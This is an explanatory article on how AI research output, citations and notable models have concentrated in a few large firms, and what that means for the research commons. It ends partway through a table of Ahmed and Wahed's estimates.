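# The concentration of AI research in a few large technology firms and its effect on the research commons

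## How AI research is published and what the research commons is

Computing power, skilled people and influence in artificial intelligence (AI) research have become concentrated in a small number of large companies. In the 2010s these were mainly Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta). OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Alibaba have since become prominent too. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) argued in *The De-democratization of AI* that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems, had shifted the production of AI knowledge to fewer and richer organisations, a change they called de-democratisation. This concentration matters outside universities because AI researchers build on one another's papers, code and data. A company can add to that shared stock or draw on it and give little back, and it may do both at different times.

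### Where results appear

In computer science, selective conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. Authors submit a full paper by a deadline, other researchers review it, and the conference publishes the papers it accepts. Tenure committees give these papers considerable weight. For NeurIPS 2026 (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), full papers were due on 6 May and authors learned the outcome on 24 September. NeurIPS has separate tracks for main papers, evaluations and datasets, and position papers.

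NeurIPS began in Denver in 1987 with about 600 scientists and 90 papers. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, put the 2026 main track at 7,896 papers, compared with 6,352 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and 5,355 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track drew 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52 per cent. Counts of conference papers leave out both rejected papers and work that organisations chose not to submit.

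Journals play a smaller role. The 2026 NeurIPS programme included 88 papers that three journals had already accepted, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so that their authors could present them at the conference (NeurIPS, 2026).

Researchers post many papers on public servers as preprints, before peer review and months before any conference meets. A firm that releases a new model often describes it in a technical report or a post on its own website, and it alone decides how much detail to give about the data, the training and the size of the model. These reports do not appear in conference proceedings, so a firm that moved its most important work into them would publish fewer conference papers but might not lose influence.

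### Affiliations, citations and two ways of counting

Nearly every study of who produces AI research starts with the affiliations and citations in published papers. An affiliation is the employer or institution an author lists under their name. A citation is a paper's reference to an earlier one, and researchers use citation counts as a rough gauge of how much others have used a piece of work.

Affiliations and citations both need processing before they can be compared. Authors spell the same laboratory's name in several ways, and a large company may own several laboratories with different names. Ahmed and Wahed took affiliations from Scopus, a commercial database of publications, used software to match similar spellings, and checked the remaining cases by hand with three assistants. They counted DeepMind, Google Brain and the driverless-car company Waymo as Google. To find less familiar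 companies, they searched for endings such as "ltd", "inc" and "gmbh". Citations need adjusting because older papers have had more time to collect them. In *Killing the Golden Goose?*, the economists Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015) divided each article's citations by the average for its cohort, so an article with thirty citations in a group averaging ten would have a weight of three.

Even after cleaning, affiliation data shows only where an author works, or one of the places they work. It doesn't show who paid for the project or whose computers ran the experiments, so a professor with a company grant and a university address appears as a university author.

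Authors with two employers raise a different problem, which is how to divide the credit for a paper. Under full counting, any group with at least one author on a paper gets credit for one whole paper. Under fractional counting, each author brings an equal share of the paper and splits that share equally among their affiliations:

credit to an affiliation = (1 ÷ number of authors) × (1 ÷ number of that author's affiliations)

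Ahmed and Wahed illustrate the rule with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who at the time held posts at both New York University and Facebook. Suppose LeCun writes a paper with one other person, who works only for Google. LeCun's half of the paper splits into a quarter for the university and a quarter for Facebook, and the other half goes to Google. The group of large technology firms receives 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, and the university's group receives 1/4. Full counting gives each of the two groups 1, so that a single paper yields two credits. (A tally company by company would yield three, since Facebook and Google would each get one.)

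The choice between full and fractional counting can change results substantially. If a paper has nine university authors and one company author, full counting credits the company with a whole paper and fractional counting credits it with a tenth. Full counting is suited to measuring how much research firms take part in, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring their share of the authorship. Percentages from full counting can add up to more than 100, so a rise in the firms' share may not mean an equal loss for universities.

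### What training a model requires, and why 2012 matters

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers are set through training rather than written by hand. In training, a computer shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers.

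AI research depends on compute, data and skilled people, and *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, an essay from the American policy institute Brookings, treats these three inputs as the key to who can compete. Compute is the processing power used in training. Data are the examples a model is trained on, which for large models can run to billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people matter more here than in some other fields because researchers still have only a limited understanding of why deep learning works. Much of the know-how has never reached a textbook and stays with people who have trained many models, so a university that loses such a person loses their knowledge too.

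Ahmed and Wahed model an organisation's output of knowledge as depending on its existing knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort, with more of any of them yielding more output. An organisation need not own every input, since a university can work with a firm and use the firm's machines. If a new method makes equipment more important, organisations that neither own it nor have a partner who does should fall behind. As an example of the cost, they give an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. At the time, the robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which they call the world's largest, had an annual budget of $90 million.

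Before 2012 this mattered less, because most AI researchers used the same ordinary processors and competed mainly on the quality of their methods. That changed with the ImageNet contest, which had compared programs for recognising objects in photographs every year since 2010. Neural networks were an old idea, and many researchers thought them too slow for problems of that size. In 2012 a team entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that it had trained on graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers had designed these chips, which carry out many simple calculations at once, for video games and animation. AlexNet won by a wide margin, and the organisers called the success of deep learning an "unexpected outcome". Alex Krizhevsky, one of the winners, later recalled that offers to buy the team's work began arriving very quickly. Because so few people had expected the result, Ahmed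 and Wahed could later use 2012 as a natural experiment.

AI research became expensive over several years. Training on GPUs was fairly uncommon until 2014. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers commonly began to use 10 to 100 of them together, and from 2016 specialised chips such as Google's Tensor Processing Units allowed still larger runs. An OpenAI analysis cited by Ahmed and Wahed found that the compute in use doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Annual growth therefore rose from a factor of about 1.4 to more than 11.

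### The research commons

The research commons is the shared stock of papers, code, data, models, methods and trained people that any researcher can draw on and add to. The idea is much older than AI. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) identified four norms that scientists hold one another to, one of which he called "communism", meaning common ownership. Merton argued that scientific findings belong to the community because scientists reach them through collaboration. The discoverer keeps the recognition, and may have a law named after them, but gets no special right to use it. The norm requires scientists to communicate fully and openly, and Merton called secrecy its "antithesis". His example was Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Later scientists admired Cavendish's talent but disapproved of his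 silence, even though he had no ulterior motive.

Merton was describing what scientists expect of each other, which is not always what they do. The economist Nelson (2003) acknowledged in *The Market Economy, and the Scientific Commons*, an essay published in *Research Policy* in 2004, that scientists keep work secret until they are ready to publish and that some lie. Nelson instead defended openness on the grounds that knowledge is "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of a theorem, for example, leaves just as much for others. Keeping people away from knowledge therefore deprives them of its use without leaving more for anyone else.

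That alone would be an argument against every patent, but Nelson accepted patents on finished products. He treated scientific results differently because they are rarely products and are mainly used in further research. Nobody can tell in advance which line of research will succeed, so society does best when many people with different ideas can try. An owner who restricts access reduces the number of attempts. This holds even in fields whose practical value is obvious from the start, and Nelson thought most publicly funded research belonged to such fields. Nelson admitted that the evidence of harm was thin at the time. It came mostly from interviews with biomedical researchers, which found some patent holders who refused to license widely but few projects that had stalled because they needed many separate permissions.

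Nelson worried about patents and about universities that sold exclusive rights. A company can also close off access without a patent, by keeping its training data or weights private. But Nelson did not object to companies doing basic research. Some had explored paths that academic scientists had dismissed, and a firm that publishes what it finds enlarges the commons as much as a university does.

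Charlotte Hess, a librarian, and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, approached the subject from the study of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *An Overview of the Knowledge Commons* (2007), they define a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is open to social dilemmas, such as free riding, where people benefit from the resource but leave its upkeep to others. They classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. The examples below apply these tests to AI.

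| | Hard to keep people out | Easy to keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use subtracts little** | Public goods: useful knowledge; a published method, code or weights that anyone can download | Toll goods: journal subscriptions; a dataset for paying customers |
| **Use subtracts a lot** | Common-pool resources: libraries, irrigation systems; the time of volunteer conference reviewers | Private goods: personal computers; a company's processors, a researcher's working hours |

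A thousand laboratories can copy the same paper, code or model weights without using them up. Processors and skilled researchers' time are more limited, because a chip busy with one training run is not available for another, and a researcher cannot work full-time for both a university and a firm. Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, draw a related distinction between ideas, the artifacts that express them (such as an article or a database) and the facilities that store artifacts and make them available. In AI, artifacts have become more dependent on facilities. Anyone can read a paper, but researchers also need the machines to repeat its experiment, or to run a very large model whose weights are free to download. As a result, the stock of shared research can grow while the number of people able to use all of it shrinks.

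Writers disagree about how free a resource must be to count as a commons. Hess and Ostrom (2003) note in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig treats a commons as something everyone may enjoy without permission, whereas in their own tradition groups often manage shared resources under rules. A model with open weights (parameters that its developer has released for download) and a licence that forbids some uses would not be a commons in Lessig's sense but could be one in theirs. The best-known principles in Hess and Ostrom's tradition for keeping a commons healthy come from small, fairly uniform communities, and Hess (2012) noted in *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons* that nobody had yet tested them on global commons with large inequalities between regions.

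### Corporate science outside AI

The arrival of companies at AI conferences contrasts with the earlier trend in corporate research. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that large American corporations moved away from science between 1980 and 2006. Their 2015 working paper covers 1,014 publicly traded companies with at least one patent, and about 312,000 scientific articles with an author from one of them. Among firms with research and development spending, the share that published in a given year fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to about 5 per cent in 2007, while the share that patented rose from 15 per cent to just under 25 per cent.

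Arora and colleagues concluded that large firms had left the search for new ideas to universities and small companies and had kept development and sales for themselves. They doubted that firms were still doing science and had merely stopped publishing it, for two reasons. First, publication fell most steeply in basic research journals, whereas firms hiding commercially valuable findings would mainly have avoided applied journals. Second, buyers of other companies had come to pay less for a target's scientific record, which they would have no reason to do if in-house science were as valuable as ever and merely hidden.

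The number of company papers at AI conferences has grown, which Ahmed and Wahed say contradicts the general trend. According to the Brookings essay, one reason is that basic and applied work overlap in AI, so the work is hard to divide between universities and companies. For example, the transformer, the network design ChatGPT uses, came from basic research that Google staff published in 2017, and companies put it into their models almost immediately. The essay predicts that industry will remain strong in both kinds of work.

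### Four claims about concentration

People who worry about the concentration of AI research often have several concerns, and evidence for one may not support another.

One claim is that firms dominate the field's output, meaning its papers, most cited work and leading models. Researchers can test this by counting, but the results depend on whether each institution gets full or fractional credit for a joint paper, and conference counts miss company reports.

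Firms could dominate the inputs to research, such as compute, data and skilled people, without dominating the papers, if universities gained enough access to those inputs through joint projects or public computing centres. If firms do publish a large share of papers, that does not prove that compute is the reason, because they may also have hired the better researchers.

Another claim is that firms steer which questions researchers study. Counting papers does little to test this, because company scientists might write thousands of papers on problems that academics chose, or write very few while their firms shape the field through grants, widely used software, or the benchmarks (standard tests) on which researchers compare their systems. The Brookings essay warns that the pursuit of profit will draw effort towards replacing workers and away from applications with a public benefit. Testing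 that requires looking at what people study and who pays them, and ideally at what they would have studied otherwise, which is much harder to observe.

The last claim is that firms are withdrawing from the commons. The Brookings essay criticizes the lack of public access to the training data and methods behind ChatGPT. Unlike in the retreat that Arora and colleagues documented, these firms would continue doing the research but share less of it. This would also complicate the claim about output, because if leading firms stop submitting their best work to conferences, their share of papers falls and the field looks less concentrated even as outsiders can see less of what the firms know.

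## Counts of papers, citations and models by organisation

According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), academic institutions produced 68.1 per cent of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4 per cent and industry 11.5 per cent. In 2025 industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models, or 91.6 per cent, and academia produced one. Five more came from collaborations between companies and universities, and two from other organisations. Whether a few firms dominate AI research therefore depends on what one counts and how one credits joint work.

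### Who writes the papers

Stanford HAI uses an automatic classifier to pick out English-language AI publications from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly records. It found about 258,000 for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Fewer than a quarter of them appeared at conferences. Stanford HAI counts each publication equally, so a journal article that applies a familiar method to hospital records has the same weight as the most important NeurIPS paper of the year.

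Companies account for a larger share of papers at leading AI conferences than in AI publishing overall. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, used Microsoft's database of academic papers to collect AI work published in journals and conferences from 2012 to 2021. About 72,000 papers came from universities alone, 3,800 from universities and companies together, and 1,500 from companies alone, so roughly 7 per cent had a company author. In a separate sample from five leading AI conferences, the share was between 18 and 19 per cent. Industry's share also varies by country. In the AI Index, it was about a quarter in the United States in 2024 and 18 per cent in China, where government institutions contributed more than companies.

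The AI Index leaves publications with unknown affiliations out of its breakdown by sector, and there may be many of them. In 2024, 39.3 per cent of AI publications had no known country, an increase that Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's coverage. If those papers also lack a known sector, papers known to come from industry make up only 7 per cent of the total, and industry's true share could be anywhere from 7 to 46 per cent.

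The extremes are unlikely, because a study has examined a similar set of papers with unknown affiliations. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied how AI research teams changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They collected about 127,000 preprints posted between 2021 and 2025 in the AI category of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown based on its authors' affiliations, and also on their email addresses where the affiliations were unclear. The model labelled 93 of 100 hand-checked papers correctly.

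Even so, 37 per cent of the 2025 papers remained unknown. Maganur and Kejriwal then read fifty unknown papers from each year. Depending on the year, between 62 and 82 per cent were academic and between 6 and 14 per cent came from industry alone, with the rest mixed. The samples are small, with a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points, but they suggest that most of the unknown papers come from universities.

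Dividing the unknown papers in these proportions makes 64 per cent of the 2025 preprints academic, 9 per cent industry and 28 per cent mixed. More than a third therefore have a company author, about three times the industry share in the AI Index. The gap arises partly because the two sources cover different pools of papers, and partly because Stanford HAI's sector shares add up to 100 per cent, so a paper with both academic and company authors can't count in full for each sector.

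The proportions for 2021 were almost the same (64, 9 and 27 per cent), although the number of papers more than tripled in between. ChatGPT did not noticeably change the balance between universities and firms in this category. The average number of authors rose from 4.6 in 2021 to 7.7 in 2025 for industry-only papers, and from 3.8 to 4.8 for academic papers. Paper counts do not reflect team size, so they increasingly understate how much labour firms put in.

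Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether academics and company researchers work together more than they used to. A larger team is more likely to include someone from each side by chance alone, so they compared the share of mixed papers with the share that would result if authors teamed up at random. If a fraction *p* of authors are academics and the rest work in industry, the probability that a random team of *k* people is mixed is

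1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because the only alternatives are a team made up entirely of academics or entirely of company staff. Suppose that seven in ten authors are academics. A team of five would then be mixed with a probability of 1 − 0.7^5 − 0.3^5, or about 83 per cent. Maganur and Kejriwal averaged this probability over the real team sizes in each month and divided the observed share of mixed papers by the result. An index of 1 would mean that the two groups write together as often as chance predicts. The monthly values mostly lay between 0.23 and 0.37, and between 0.33 and 0.47 once the unknown papers had been shared out.

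A value below 1 is not very surprising, because researchers in any field write mainly with people in their own laboratory. Maganur and Kejriwal did not calculate the index for another science, so their results don't show whether AI is unusual. They also assumed that mixed papers have equal numbers of academic and industry authors. If a typical mixed paper has four academics and one company adviser, this assumption overstates the number of industry authors, which raises the expected amount of mixing and pushes the index down. The index stayed roughly flat for five years, and this trend is more informative than its level. Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that the compute divide (Ahmed and Wahed's term for unequal access to computing power) is holding collaboration back, but they had no data on computing power.

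### What makes a model notable

The 95 models of 2025 come from a hand-picked list. The research group Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it passes at least one of several tests:

- it improved on the state of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- it has more than 5,000 citations (an older version of the rules asked for 1,000);
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it cost more than $1 million to train, in 2023 prices, or at least 1 per cent as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
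- it has historical significance, or Epoch's staff judge it as notable as the models that pass the other tests.

The tests for cost and users favour companies almost by definition. A university group that finds a better way of training and demonstrates it on a small, cheap model meets neither test. To be listed, it would need a benchmark record or 5,000 citations, and that many citations usually take years. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census of AI models. The 91.6 per cent is therefore good evidence of who builds large, popular and record-setting systems, but much weaker evidence of who had the ideas behind them.

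The sector labels also leave out some university work. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* explains that Epoch labels a model a collaboration only if at least 30 per cent of its authors come from each side. A model with one university author for every four from a company therefore counts as industry. The tally by organisation credits everyone involved, so Tsinghua University can have four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois three, while academia as a sector has one. But even if every labelled collaboration were counted as academic, universities would have only six of the 95 models.

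### The hundred most cited papers

Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, which is closer to a measure of influence. Academia had the most papers on the list every year. The list included 17 papers from industry alone for 2021, 19 for 2022 and six for 2024. Yet in the count by organisation, Google and Stanford University tied for first in 2024 with seven papers each, and Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had five each.

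The tally by organisation uses full counting, so a paper by authors from Stanford and Google adds one to each organisation's total, but the tally by sector doesn't count it as an industry paper. Google's seven papers outnumber the six that industry wrote alone, so at least one of them must have had authors from outside industry. Unless Google and Microsoft wrote some papers together, at least six of their twelve had authors from outside industry.

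The fall from 19 to six could mean that firms are publishing less of their best work, or that they write more of it with universities. It could also be partly noise, because 13 papers is a small change in a list of 100 and the 2024 papers had had little time to collect citations. The list will shift as more citations arrive. Companies were still part of the influential literature in 2024, with two of the three best-known firms of the 2010s near the top of the list.

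### How concentrated industry's own output is

Company-written AI papers are concentrated among a few firms. Färber and Tampakis found that about 170 companies published AI research on their own between 2012 and 2021, and half of these published no more than two papers. Google published 222 papers, nearly one in seven of the total, followed by IBM with 150, Microsoft with 110 and Facebook with 80. The ten most prolific firms together wrote more than half of the papers.

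Citations were much more concentrated than papers. Google's papers had over 74,000 citations, more than any university's; the University of California, Berkeley, came closest with over 53,000. Microsoft had nearly 17,000 and Facebook just under 10,000. These three firms wrote just over a quarter of the company papers and received almost 80 per cent of the citations. The eight most-cited companies were all American, followed by the French car-parts maker Valeo and the Chinese firm Tencent.

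The leading organisations differ depending on which conferences are counted. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two long-established conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, for the years 2010 to 2023. They took affiliations from the papers' PDFs because the databases other researchers use omit some of these papers or record them inaccurately. Of the papers examined, 1,919 were written jointly by companies and universities. Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, was on 612 of them, Alibaba on 544, the rest of Microsoft Research on 407, Tencent on 203 and Google on 57. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers were Chinese.

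The American dominance in Färber and Tampakis's figures does not hold in every part of the field, and a study that looked only at NeurIPS and ICML would miss much of the Chinese firms' work with universities. The ranking also depends on how laboratories are grouped. Microsoft has two entries, and its Beijing laboratory alone is close to Alibaba, but Microsoft as a whole is well ahead.

The organisations producing the most notable models have changed. The figures below are from Stanford HAI, include joint models and count DeepMind as part of Google.

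| Organisation | Notable models, 2014–25 | Notable models, 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 12 |
| Meta | 86 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 59 | 19 |
| Microsoft | 42 | not among the 20 organisations listed |
| Nvidia | 29 | 2 |
| Stanford University | 26 | not among the 20 organisations listed |
| Tsinghua University | 26 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 7 |

Google made about a quarter of some 800 notable models over the whole period, but about an eighth of those released in 2025. Meta fell from second place to a tie with several smaller developers. OpenAI released nearly a third of all its notable models in 2025, and Anthropic more than half. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic had the highest counts that year.

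This turnover counts against the idea that the same few companies have locked up the field. Two of the four leaders of 2025 are firms that started out as AI laboratories and had no search engine or social network to pay for their work. However, the degree of concentration has hardly changed. The top four organisations had about 47 per cent of the notable models over the twelve years and about 52 per cent in 2025, if one ignores the possibility that some made models together. The newcomers have taken the place of other companies, and the universities that once appeared high on the list have slipped further down. (A firm that releases a new model every month or two also collects more entries than one that releases a single model a year, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may reflect its release schedule as much as its research.)

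Any study that defines large technology firms by a list from the 2010s will include Oracle or IBM and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What citations show about influence

Citations are the usual measure of an organisation's influence on research, and company papers in AI average many more than university papers. In Färber and Tampakis's data, AI papers by companies alone averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers 70 and university papers about 17. They found no such gap in electrical engineering, the one other field they checked, where company papers averaged 7.4 citations and university papers 8.3. In AI, the three groups were nearly level in 2012, and company papers pulled ahead from 2013. This may explain why Hartmann and Henkel, who studied AI conference papers from 2004 to 2016, found no clear difference between companies and universities.

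A few papers receive most of the citations, so averages are a poor guide. BERT, a language model that Google researchers described in 2018, had more than 15,000 citations, about a fifth of Google's total. Without Google, the average for company papers falls from 83.6 citations to 41.3, and without the top three firms it falls to 24.3, still above the university average. In the sample of five leading conferences, the average company paper had 80 citations and the average university paper had 24. The median was five for both, so the difference in averages came from a small number of highly cited papers.

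To reduce the effect of these hits, Färber and Tampakis ranked all papers by citations, gave each a score from 1 (the bottom half) to 6 (the top 1 per cent), and averaged the scores. A random set of papers would average 1.91. University papers averaged almost exactly that, company papers 2.34, and papers written by companies and universities together 2.67. Firms therefore have an advantage in this larger dataset even when no single paper can dominate the average. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage for papers that companies funded, whoever wrote them.

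A citation counts the same whether the citing researchers adopted the earlier paper's central idea, used its software, compared results with it or disagreed with it. Färber and Tampakis warn against reading their results as a ranking of quality, which also involves originality, soundness and value to society. A paper from a famous laboratory may draw citations partly because more people have heard of it. Färber and Tampakis looked up each paper's score for mentions in newspapers, blogs, policy documents and social media, and found that company papers averaged 28.6 against 12 for university papers, though the median was again the same.

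One way to measure influence more closely is to check whether the papers that cite a work also take up its ideas. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, using 166,455 AI papers published up to 2020. They defined Big Tech as 17 technology companies that were among the world's 60 most valuable firms between 2016 and 2019: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Qualcomm, Samsung, SAP, Siemens, Tencent and TSMC. Almost 98 per cent of the papers had no author from these companies, and about 0.5 per cent had only authors from them.

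Giziński and colleagues treated each noun phrase in a paper's abstract, such as "deep learning" or "fairness", as a "meme", meaning an idea that can pass from one paper to another. For each phrase they calculated two probabilities:

sticking factor = papers that use the phrase and cite a paper using it ÷ all papers that cite a paper using it

sparking factor = papers that use the phrase without citing a paper using it ÷ all papers that cite no paper using it

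The meme score is the phrase's frequency multiplied by the sticking factor and divided by the sparking factor. A phrase scores highly if it often appears in papers that cite work containing it and seldom in other papers. This filters out many stock phrases.

Their toy example has six papers, and papers 1, 2 and 3 use a phrase. Papers 2, 4 and 5 cite earlier work containing the phrase, but only paper 2 repeats it, so the sticking factor is 1/3. Two of the three papers that do not cite such work also use the phrase, so the sparking factor is 2/3. The phrase appears in half of the papers, so its meme score is 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4. Giziński and colleagues compared companies with universities by recalculating the sticking factor using only citations to papers from one group. If papers 1 and 3 came from Big Tech, the sticking factor for Big Tech would be 1/2, because paper 2 cites paper 1 and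 repeats the phrase, while paper 5 cites paper 3 and does not.

Across all phrases, the sticking factors of academia, Big Tech and companies in general did not differ significantly. But the same phrase stuck most often when the cited paper came from Big Tech, less often when it came from another company, and least often when it came from academia. Big Tech's lead was especially clear for ideas connected with data. Both results can hold because academics write about a much wider range of topics. An obscure medical term may pass reliably between a handful of specialists, and many such terms raise the academic average. Joint papers by Big Tech and universities were the most cited, which agrees with Färber and Tampakis.

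Giziński and colleagues concluded that talk of Big Tech's dominance is too simple, which seems fair for the period they studied. But their method has some weaknesses. It treats two names for the same idea as different memes, and its filter let through words such as "paper" and "results", so about a fifth of the top phrases meant little or fit no topic. A paper that cites both a Google study and a university study on the same subject counts for both groups, which makes the groups harder to compare. The method also can't show why an idea spreads better from a company. The company may have described it more convincingly, released code that made it easier to use, or been better known.

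A later result favours the firms more strongly. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of several hundred thousand conference papers and 173 notable models. In that study, papers by industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and to be "disruptive", which usually means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work that came before it.

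### Work that never becomes a paper

These studies count only published work that databases index, so they miss startups that publish nothing. Giziński and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their research in unconventional formats, such as interactive web pages, which the standard indexes leave out. The data in their study also stop at 2020, before generative AI became the centre of the field.

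Model counts capture this work better. Epoch AI prefers to source each entry from a journal article, conference paper, preprint or technical report, but accepts an announcement or news story if none exists. A company that releases a model with only a blog post can still appear on the list. This helps explain why the firms that lead the model counts can have such a small place in the paper counts.

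Model counts leave out theoretical results, datasets, evaluation methods and studies of how existing models work, unless someone also trains a model that meets one of Epoch's criteria. Much university research falls into these categories. Neither paper counts nor model counts include experiments that companies keep private.

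## Ahmed and Wahed's study of conference papers before and after 2012

Counts of papers and models show how prominent companies are in AI research, but not why. Ahmed and Wahed looked for the reason by treating AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for some groups and not others, so researchers can compare them much as they would in a trial. Ahmed and Wahed concluded that the sudden rise of deep learning had brought more papers from large technology firms and elite universities into the leading AI conferences and had crowded out lower-ranked universities, largely because of unequal access to compute. They made a good case that authorship shifted in this way, but their evidence that compute caused the shift is much weaker.

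### The prediction

Ahmed and Wahed treated equipment as one of the inputs in their model of knowledge production. From this model, they predicted that when equipment becomes both more important and more expensive, organisations with access to it will publish more and the rest will publish less. The economist Paula Stephan had suggested in 2012 that costly equipment could widen the gap between haves and have-nots in science, but Ahmed and Wahed knew of no study that had tested the idea.

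Earlier research had found that Bitnet, an early computer network linking universities, made it cheaper to work with distant colleagues and helped middle-ranking universities more than elite ones. Another study found that information technology helped scientists at non-elite institutions more than those at elite ones. Ahmed and Wahed reasoned that if cheaper tools had narrowed the gap, more expensive ones should widen it.

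A shift towards firms and elite universities would fit the model equally well if data or skilled people, rather than compute, had caused it.

### The papers and the groups

Ahmed and Wahed collected 175,491 papers from 2000 to 2019 from 63 conferences on CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at prestigious conferences. They left out a conference's papers for any year in which the database had fewer than 25 of them, since the record was probably incomplete, and left out one AI conference because it had too little data from before 2012. This left 171,394 papers from 57 conferences.

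Ten of these are AI conferences, which form the treated group, the one affected by the event. They are AAAI and IJCAI in general AI; CVPR, ECCV and ICCV in computer vision; NeurIPS, ICML and KDD in machine learning and data mining; and ACL and EMNLP in language processing. The other 47, the controls, come from the rest of computer science, including networks, databases, cryptography, graphics and robotics.

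Ahmed and Wahed defined large technology firms as the 46 technology companies in *Fortune* magazine's 2018 list of the world's 500 largest companies. The 46 include Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook, Alibaba and Tencent, but also the consultancy Accenture and the appliance maker Midea. Baidu, Nvidia and Uber were too small for the list. Ahmed and Wahed grouped universities by their place in the 2018 QS World University Rankings. They used full counting, but counted a paper only once per group, even if two of the 46 firms wrote it together.

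### How the method builds a comparison

A simpler design, difference-in-differences, would have compared the change at AI conferences with the change at other conferences. If large firms' papers rose from 20 to 60 at a typical AI conference and from 10 to 15 at a typical control conference, the estimated effect would be 40 − 5 = 35 papers. This estimate is valid only if both kinds of conference would have followed parallel trends without deep learning. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the trends were parallel before 2012. Ahmed and Wahed plotted firms' share of papers at each conference and could not confirm that the trends were parallel.

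They turned instead to the generalised synthetic control method, which the political scientist Yiqing Xu set out in *Generalized Synthetic Control Method* (2017). The older synthetic control method takes a single treated case and builds a weighted average of untreated cases that tracked it closely before the event. After the event, the weighted average serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Xu's version can handle many treated cases at once. Ahmed and Wahed's equation is

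Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜθᵢₜ + xᵢₜβ + λᵢfₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

where *i* is a conference and *t* is a year.

- Yᵢₜ is the number of papers from one group, such as the large technology firms.
- δᵢₜ is 1 for an AI conference from 2012 onwards and 0 in every other case.
- θᵢₜ is the effect of the event, which can differ between conferences and between years.
- xᵢₜ is the total number of papers at the conference, and β is how many of the group's papers the model expects for each one.
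- fₜ stands for common factors, which are unmeasured influences that change over time and act on all the conferences. λᵢ, the factor loading, is how strongly a given conference responds to them.
- αᵢ is a constant level for each conference, ηₜ is a shift that all conferences share in a given year, and εᵢₜ is random error.

Difference-in-differences omits the term λᵢfₜ. Xu illustrated the term's role with a study of American states that let voters register on election day. One of the factors the method found was a sharp rise in turnout across the South after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and the eleven states with the largest loadings on it were the eleven former Confederate states. A common influence had affected some states far more than others, which violates the assumption of parallel trends. The estimated effect of election-day registration on turnout was about five percentage points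 with Xu's method, compared with less than one point, well within the margin of error, with an ordinary fixed-effects model.

The calculation has three steps. The first estimates β and the common factors using only the 47 control conferences. The second uses the AI conferences' records from before 2012 to estimate how strongly each responds to those factors. The third combines these estimates to predict each AI conference's numbers for 2012 to 2019 if the event had not taken place. Suppose a single factor rose by five units after 2012, and an AI conference had previously gained two large-firm papers for every unit. The method would predict ten more such papers. If the conference gained fifty, the estimated effect would be forty papers.

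The software chooses the number of factors by leaving out one year before 2012 at a time, predicting it from the others, and keeping the number that predicts best. The main estimate is the average treatment effect on the treated, which is the gap between the actual and predicted number of papers, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012. Ahmed and Wahed repeated the calculation on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied.

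### The estimates

The table gives the results in papers per conference per year. An effect is "not significant" if chance variation could easily have produced it. Ahmed and Wahed estimated the effect for each group separately. The groups overlap because a paper with both Google and Nvidia authors counts for two kinds of firm.

| Group | Average, all 57 conferences | Effect, full counting | Effect, fractional counting |
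|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 41.7 | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology firms | 23.2 | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Other firms on the *Fortune* list | 6.4 | −0.9 (not significant) | not given |
| Firms not on the list | 14.3 | +16.1 | not given |
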